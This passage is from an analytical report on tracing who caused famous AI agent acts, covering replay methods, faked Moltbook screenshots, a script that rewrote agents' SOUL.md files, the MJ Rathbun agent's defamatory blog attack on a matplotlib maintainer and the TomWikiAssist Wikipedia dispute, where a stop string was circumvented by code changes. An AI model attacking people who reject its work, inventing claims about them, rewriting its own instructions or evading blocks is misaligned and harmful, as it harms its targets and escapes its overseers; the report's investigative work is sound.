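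6. Count how many runs of each version produce the post, using a definition of "the same post" fixed in advance.

The unchanged runs are essential because an agent may behave differently on another try even when nothing has changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used a similar control to test whether AI models could repair other agents' mistakes. They replaced one action in a failed run and let the agent continue from there five times, then let it continue five times from the original action. They counted only the difference between the two success rates as the effect of the repair.

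Removing a message also shortens the conversation, which could itself affect the output. One control for this, listed in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), is to replace the message with neutral text of the same length. For example, a remark about the weather might replace "tell Moltbook about the garden". The paper also describes keeping the words and changing only who appears to have said them. If the agent posts about the garden when the suggestion comes from its owner but not when the same words come from another agent's post, the owner's authority made the difference.

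The agent may also have copied the owner's request into a memory note. If the researcher deletes the owner's message but leaves the note, the agent will probably still post, and the owner will seem to have had no influence. The researcher has to remove the note too, or start the replay from a point before the message arrived.

A less demanding version replays only the decision to post. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which presents a method for improving how agents manage their context, keeps everything up to one decision fixed and edits only the text the model sees at that point. It then samples the model's response to the original and edited versions repeatedly and compares the results. On Moltbook, the replay could start just after the agent had read the feed, so the researcher wouldn't need a working copy of the forum. But it would miss any effect the removed text had earlier in the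 run, such as leading the agent to visit the forum.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. A researcher picks one post from each of four agents and replays it 20 times in each of four versions. The table shows how many runs produced a post on the same theme.

| Theme of the post | Nothing removed | Owner's message removed | Posting instruction removed | Both removed | Most likely origin |
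|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's garden | 18 | 3 | 17 | 1 | Owner nudge |
| Losing memory between sessions | 16 | 15 | 2 | 1 | Standing instruction |
| The owner's new app | 17 | 16 | 16 | 2 | Either request was enough |
| A strange bug | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | Possibly self-initiated |

For the garden post, removing the owner's message lowers the posting rate from 90% to 15%, a fall of 75 percentage points. With only 20 runs of each version, the 95% interval for the fall is wide, from about 46 to 87 points. Even a 46-point fall is large, so the owner's message very probably led to the post.

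For the post about memory, removing the owner's message lowers the rate by only 5 points, from 80% to 75%, with an interval from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 21. The message wasn't necessary, but with 20 runs the researcher can't rule out that it made the post somewhat more likely. Measuring the difference to within 10 points either way would take about 135 runs of each version.

The app post had two overlapping requests behind it, which only the fourth version reveals.

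The agent still posts about the bug after every removal. Before calling the post self-initiated, the researcher would still have to check that no other text, such as an old memory note or another agent's invitation, asked for it. If nothing did, the result would be much stronger evidence of initiative than a log alone, because it would show that the agent tends to make such a post without being asked.

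### Obstacles to a replay

The random variation in a model's output is difficult to switch off. *Causal Agent Replay* explains that hosted models still vary when their temperature (the control for this randomness) is set to zero, partly because their arithmetic depends on how many requests the server is handling together. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat its output exactly, but many Moltbook agents ran on hosted models.

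Canale and Soulis took 143 recorded runs in a simulated company office, restored the exact state of each and let the agent continue five times without changing anything. They kept a run only if at least four of the five repeats ended as the original had, and 40 of the 143 didn't pass.

Famous posts may be even harder to reproduce because people noticed them for being unusual. If an agent would write a post on only 5% of its visits, 20 unchanged runs would produce it once on average. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 1% rate takes roughly 280 runs of each version. If a post never reappears, it could have come from an owner's message missing from the log, or it could just have been a rare sample.

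Models can also become unavailable. During the work for *Read and Ignore*, the researchers' provider stopped serving Claude Sonnet 4, so they replaced it with Sonnet 4.5 for the last 600 runs, which used a new prompt asking agents to see what needed doing. Sonnet 4.5 wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4 under the open-ended prompts. The new prompt hardly changed the other nine models' results, so the change of model is the more likely reason for the increase. Replaying a January post on a newer model could mislead in the same way. Outsiders often don't know which model to use anyway. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Moltbook agents named one in their profiles.

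Even an owner who kept the files may not have everything a replay needs. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* warns that a text history can't restore hidden state, undo irreversible actions or return an outside service to its earlier state. On Moltbook, the feed is the main difficulty. An intact transcript contains the posts the agent read, but in a replay the agent may open a thread that the transcript doesn't include. An archive may have that thread's text but not the votes and order at the time of the original run.

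The record of the forum's instructions has gaps too. Only twelve of the archived copies that Zerhoudi and colleagues compared are of the heartbeat routine. The first copy of the March redesign dates from March 5, several days after the redesign's estimated start, so nobody can be sure which version an agent read on March 2. The first posts by Dominus and S1nth are older than any of the copies.

Replays can also agree with one another and still differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a test environment, using a fixed script in place of a language model and tools that failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random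 numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers restored that as well, every copy matched the original. A forum replay therefore needs checking against the original log.

### Replays of famous posts

Nobody appears to have published a controlled replay of a famous Moltbook post, or of the article in which MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, attacked a software developer on its blog. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the agent's operator switched between several models, so anyone replaying the article would first have to establish which model wrote it.

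A partial test is still possible for some posts without the owner's files. A researcher could give new agents the January versions of OpenClaw's templates, a copy of Moltbook's early feed and an open request like the one S1nth described. If many of them wrote jokes about having opinions after four hours of life, such a request would be enough to explain S1nth's post, though the test couldn't show that S1nth's owner had sent one.

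## Individual cases traced to their source

The evidence about the best-known acts comes from people who traced them by hand, because nobody has replayed a famous post. They looked for the post, then for the account's owner, who in a few cases talked to them.

### The viral screenshots

The posts that alarmed people in Moltbook's first days spread largely as screenshots on X. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, looked into several of them. He traced some to marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that didn't exist. Platformer found much the same. One popular image showed a CAPTCHA, supposedly built by agents to keep people out, that required 10,000 clicks in less than a second. It was fake, as was the credit card leak. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called events on the forum "the most incredible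 sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but the screenshots he was quoting were also fake.

A case is easiest to settle when the post never existed, because no agent can have chosen to write it. But an owner or moderator may have deleted a real post, so a failed search is strong evidence that the post never existed only if someone searched early or had an archive.

The source of a post is harder to judge when it promotes a product or service. Several screenshots showed agents asking for a way to talk privately, and Platformer reported that these posts appeared to promote commercial services. Alexander looked into eudaemon_0, the forum's best-known advocate of encrypted messaging between agents. Its owner had built the app it recommended. Alexander saw this as "excessive AI loyalty" rather than rebellion, perhaps with some direct control by the owner.

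The app explains why eudaemon_0 kept returning to the subject, but the agent could have promoted the app on a routine visit without a message from its owner. Tracing a post to a marketer therefore shows that the marketer had a motive, but doesn't show that they requested the post.

Even a verified account could be misleading. A Moltbook account named after Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted a tender essay about its love for Elon Musk, and Grok's real X account had confirmed that the Moltbook account was its own. Alexander didn't believe this, because Grok lacked the software an agent needs to post on Moltbook. Someone then admitted to setting up the account with "an exploit". Alexander guessed that they might simply have asked Grok on X to repeat the verification sentence.

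Another agent, Shellraiser, declared itself king and collected 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents Alexander thought there were. A cryptocurrency token in its name soon had a supposed market value of $4.35 million, which he assumed was fake. He was sure a person had orchestrated the campaign. The votes and the token make that very likely, although no message from the owner has been found.

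A stranger could also have written a real post on a real account while the database was open to anyone, as 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported.

These checks covered the posts that spread furthest, and fakes are probably overrepresented among those because their makers designed them to spread. The checks don't show what share of ordinary posts were staged by people. Platformer thought that bots did write much of the forum.

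### Crustafarianism

An agent called Memeothy founded the lobster religion and became its First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join became the prophets, who are allowed to add verses to its scripture. Platformer reported that one person's agent had created the religion and built a website for it. According to Alexander, the owner was following events closely but described them as happening "while I slept" and as "self organizing".

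The religion's posts, scripture and website are public, so it certainly existed. The owner's account of how it began is much less well supported, because no session log of the founding appears to be public.

The claim about sleep can be partly checked. Li's earliest match for the religion dates from 20:40 UTC on 29 January, which was 12:40 p.m. in California and 5:40 a.m. the next day in Japan. An owner in Japan could easily have been asleep then, while one in California was more likely awake. The agent may have done other parts of the work at other hours, so the owner's location could weaken the claim but not refute it.

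But an owner who told an agent at bedtime to start a religion, or just to do something that would go viral, could truthfully report the next morning that it all happened while they slept. A website on its own domain also normally requires a registrar account and a way to pay, so either the agent already had access to these or the owner supplied them.

Alexander suspected intervention, "maybe divine, more likely human", because Crustafarianism had outlasted most of Moltbook's religions. He found that hard to explain when Claude Opus 4.5 could complete four-hour tasks only about half the time.

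Another possible reason comes from a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. To become a prophet, an agent had to run a script from the religion's website that rewrote its SOUL.md. The new text began "You are an awakened agent" and included the religion's five tenets, so a convert would still have been reading them days after forgetting the conversation that led it to join.

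If the comment is accurate, the converts' later religious posts followed a standing instruction written by whoever wrote the script. The first post by Memeothy, the founder, could still have come from its owner, its routine or the model's own choice of subject.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The best-documented famous act by an OpenClaw agent is a blog post, not a forum post. The record includes a public code discussion, a log of the agent's activity, a character file and a statement from the person who ran the agent, and no famous Moltbook post has all four.

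Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, asked the project to accept a small change that would make the code faster. The agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had prepared that task as practice for new programmers, and matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the change, so he closed the request.

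The agent replied in the discussion with a link to its blog, where it had published "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, about 1,100 words long, the agent used Shambaugh's contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy. It attributed his decision to fear of competition ("It's insecurity, plain and simple") and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Fight back". It later apologised, then kept offering code to other projects.

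In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the incident, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had acted "autonomously". He thought it more than likely that no human had told it to attack him, mainly because people often started OpenClaw agents and left them alone for a week. He didn't yet know who owned the agent, which model it used or what was in its SOUL.md.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

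Shambaugh then asked for help analysing the agent's activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet that showed how, and Shambaugh used the method to assemble a fuller record from GitHub.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February, evening | A continuous stretch of activity begins | GitHub records |
| About 8 hours later | The agent publishes the attack | GitHub records and the blog |
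| Friday 13 February, morning | The stretch ends after 59 hours, with the apology already published | GitHub records and the blog |
| About 17 February | The operator comes forward anonymously | A post on the agent's blog |

The agent was active at regular intervals day and night, which Shambaugh considered good evidence of autonomy. This pattern makes it less likely that a person did all the work by hand, but an operator could have sent an order at any point in those 59 hours. In a March interview with Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh estimated that the attack took up only one or two hours. He accepted that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time.

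The hour of publication doesn't settle this either. The post came eight hours after a Tuesday evening start, early on Wednesday morning, when an operator in the same time zone would probably have been asleep. But the operator's location isn't public. Shambaugh found some clues to it and withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. He also compared the agent's activity by time of day, but much of it was in response to other people, so he thought the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

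The speed and style of the writing are more useful evidence. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced two posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, faster than Shambaugh thought a person could. The posts were full of habits common in AI writing, such as short questions that lead into a point, while the operator's later statement had spelling mistakes, a looser structure and a different kind of apostrophe. So a model very probably wrote the attack, but someone could still have asked for it.

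### What the operator admitted and denied

The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator said the agent's instructions were broad and the later messages were short.

| What the operator reported | How it bears on the attack |
|---|---|
| Told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific projects | Could lead it to matplotlib without anyone naming the project |
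| Told it to schedule checks for mentions, new projects and issues, and to manage these itself | Could alert it to the rejection without a new message |
| Told it to blog frequently and document its activity on GitHub | Gave it a standing order to publish |
| Usually answered its reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me" | Discouraged it from asking before it replied |
| Denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication | Would leave the choice of target and tone to the agent |
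| Told it "you should act more professional" after the criticism | Came too late to affect the post |

The quoted statement also contains the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the lines on either side are denials. The Decoder also took the operator to mean that they had not commissioned the post or read it in advance.

Even if this account is entirely true, the attack doesn't fully meet the definition of a self-initiated post. The agent had a standing instruction to blog about its work on GitHub, which included the rejected contribution. But according to this account, nobody asked it to attack the person who rejected the contribution.

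The operator also doesn't say in the statement whether they messaged the agent between the rejection and the blog post. They describe what they "usually" wrote when the agent reported a comment, and give "respond how you want" as a typical message. If they sent something like that just before the agent posted its attack, the post would count as prompted by the owner, with the content left to the agent.

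The agent's own explanation is confused. In a later comment, it wrote that "MJ" had told it, but only after the incident, to work out issues with maintainers and not to waste tokens arguing. This fits the operator's claim that the correction came afterwards. But the agent also identified MJ as crabby-rathbun, its own account, so it seemed to be giving itself orders. Neither instruction matches "you should act more professional", which the operator says was their entire response to the criticism. The operator could have given more guidance at another time, or the agent could have made it up. Shambaugh advised readers not to rely much on the comment.

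The operator published on the agent's blog, which showed that they controlled it. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that this also means a person had access to the blog all along.

### Who wrote the character file

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It had "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" in place of the default line "You're becoming someone". Other lines were instructions to have strong opinions, to push back against humans or AIs that tried to intimidate the agent, and to "call things out". The only real rules were "Don't be an asshole" and not to leak private information.

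Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get past a model's safety training, and nothing about attacking anyone. He still thought its combative lines could easily have produced the post.

Those lines probably contributed, but the agent didn't follow the whole file. The file also contained "Brevity is mandatory" and an order to answer in one sentence if one was enough, yet the agent wrote 1,100 words. Nor did the agent follow the rule against being an asshole. The file makes an aggressive reply more likely, but it doesn't explain why the agent followed some lines and not others.

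It's unclear who wrote the most important lines in SOUL.md, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator couldn't say which version of the model had introduced or changed them. The operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that its files had gradually changed as a result. That is possible, because SOUL.md also included an invitation for the agent to update it.

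The free speech line contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", which is evidence against this explanation for at least one of the two lines. Shambaugh thought it sounded distinctly human. Models rarely misspell such a common word unless they are copying someone, so a person more likely typed the line. The file also included an instruction to tell the user about any change. If the agent followed it, the operator should have known about the edits, even if they paid little attention at the time.

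The agent also published a copy of SOUL.md, which matched the operator's except that it lacked the last several lines. The match is weak confirmation, because the operator had access to both copies. In its post the agent wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Dated copies of the file could show which was true. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward, but the operator's statement included only one version.

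### Why the cause is still disputed

Shambaugh eventually put odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Speed, continuous activity, the apology, no further attacks, the operator's denial |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | Anonymity, a half-hearted apology, no private logs, the ability to message the agent throughout |
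| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot to | 5% | No known earlier attack of this kind by an agent |

The 75% covers two versions of events, one in which the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md and one in which the agent gradually edited the file itself. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between them.

Shambaugh's list of evidence is thorough, and its strongest items count heavily against a human author. But they barely help distinguish an undirected agent from a directed one, because an agent working under orders would also write quickly, sound like an AI and stay active for 59 hours. The apology is only a little more helpful. Shambaugh argues that a troll wouldn't have apologised, but an operator who had ordered the attack might have wanted an apology once the reaction turned hostile.

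That leaves the operator's word as the main evidence for the first explanation over the second, and the operator had good reason to play down their own part. The simplest point in their favour is that their story required no unusual behaviour from the agent, which had a combative character, a blog and an order to use it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne disagreed because she found the attack too different from the agent's other posts. She suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally.

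Money could have been a motive too. Someone created a RATHBUN token an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News, but Shambaugh thinks the creator was more likely an opportunist with no link to the operator.

For the third explanation, Shambaugh cites a finding that people posing as bots produced an estimated 54% of Moltbook's activity. The 54% appears to be Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, which doesn't measure how many people posed as bots.

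Shambaugh has argued throughout that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack. If someone did, anyone can now harass people cheaply and anonymously, and if nobody did, agents may do it by accident. He is right that the target suffers either way. But the remedies differ, because penalties for malicious operators would do little to prevent attacks by agents whose operators didn't want one and weren't watching.

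### Tom and the Wikipedia block

In another dispute a month later, the agent's owner gave his name and spoke to the press. Tom, an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw, edited Wikipedia as TomWikiAssist. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers flagged Tom's writing as AI-generated on 6 March 2026, and that Tom then disclosed that it was an AI agent. One editor posted a string of characters meant to make Claude stop responding, another blocked the account, and Tom stopped posting.

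Days later the editor who had blocked Tom asked about its purpose, and Tom replied at length on its talk page, where editors discuss an account. Someone posted the string again, but it had no effect. Tom filed a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and lost access to the talk page as well. It then wrote about the dispute on its own blog and on Moltbook.

*The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) quotes one editor's question to the agent, Tom: "Did Bryan instruct you to edit Wikipedia", or had it decided for itself? Tom answered that it had been told to edit but had chosen the articles and made the changes without approval, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

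The owner, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software company Covexent, gives mostly the same account. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he had asked Tom to contribute to articles it found interesting. According to ForkLog, he let it work alone after the first few and stopped following everything in detail. The edits therefore came from a standing instruction that let the agent choose the subjects.

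It is less clear who started the blog post. Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that Tom write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded that the bot was performing personhood at its owner's behest, a firmer claim than "might have" supports. If he did suggest it, the post counts as an owner nudge, even if every complaint in it was Tom's. His remark also doesn't show whether the suggestion covered the Moltbook post.

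The project's GitHub history is better evidence of the operator's involvement in a different part of the story, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory as an interview does. The editor whom Tom had accused searched the history and found that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the stop string, which would explain why the string worked only once. Someone with access to the code had apparently helped the agent stay in the argument, whether or not he told it what to say.

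### Incident databases and legal records

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, lists the matplotlib case as incident 1373. The entry describes the parties as "alleged" and the deployer as unknown, which fits the evidence. But it also lists the agent, MJ Rathbun, as its own deployer and names Moltbook as one of the system's developers, although the forum's only known connection to the case is that the agent had once spent time there.

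The entry has six reports attached, and at least four are Shambaugh's own posts. Those posts contain different evidence, so they are worth more than four copies of one article, but they all reached the public through one person. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone has established the cause. Grading each claim separately would be more informative. The GitHub records show that the account published the attack, and the activity pattern supports the claim that software was running the account. The only evidence of what the agent had been told is the operator's unverified statement.

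A court could demand records that journalists can't get and databases don't contain. Shambaugh told Weiss that identifying the operator would take subpoenas, first to GitHub for the account's email address and then to Google. Those subpoenas would show who ran the agent but not what they told it. To find that out, a lawyer would want the session logs, the list of scheduled tasks, dated copies of SOUL.md and the operator's chat messages.

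The companies that supplied the models might also have copies of the prompts, which the operator couldn't have altered. But the operator had switched between providers so that no single company could see everything, and a provider may not keep prompts for long. A lawyer would also look at what the operator knew and did after publication. The operator knew about the criticism because the agent reported it to them, and they kept the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why. Their liability could depend on that as much as on who started the post. Shambaugh doesn't consider the attack libellous.

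### Why corrections lagged

A screenshot shows a few lines of text and an account name, and people can keep sharing it long after someone has shown it to be fake. The attack on Shambaugh spread in a similar way. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's blog. People who read his account or the full GitHub discussion were less likely to side with it.

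The technology site Ars Technica covered the incident in a story containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site took the story down and admitted the mistake, but some readers then assumed that the underlying events were false too, so Shambaugh asked for a clearer explanation of what the retraction covered.

Only the owners had the best evidence, so it also came out late. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed silent for six days. Tom published its complaint on 12 March, and Jacobs's remark about perhaps having suggested it became public only later that month, after Tom had presented the dispute as its own.

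The press, like owners with something to promote, benefits from the more dramatic version of these stories, because a headline about an AI taking revenge will draw more readers than one about an agent that blogs on a schedule. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* had "Wrote Angry Blogs" in its headline, although Tom had described the block itself as fair.

Careful writers can also repeat the stronger version. Shambaugh still opens his third and fourth posts by saying that the agent acted "autonomously", though he later calls the operator's role unclear in the third and puts the chance of an undirected attack at 75% in the fourth. On 19 February, Schneier (2026) repeated the original summary, including that word, in *Malicious AI*. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know this without seeing the prompt. The operator's statement describes the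 agent's instructions but doesn't include the prompt for the run that produced the attack.
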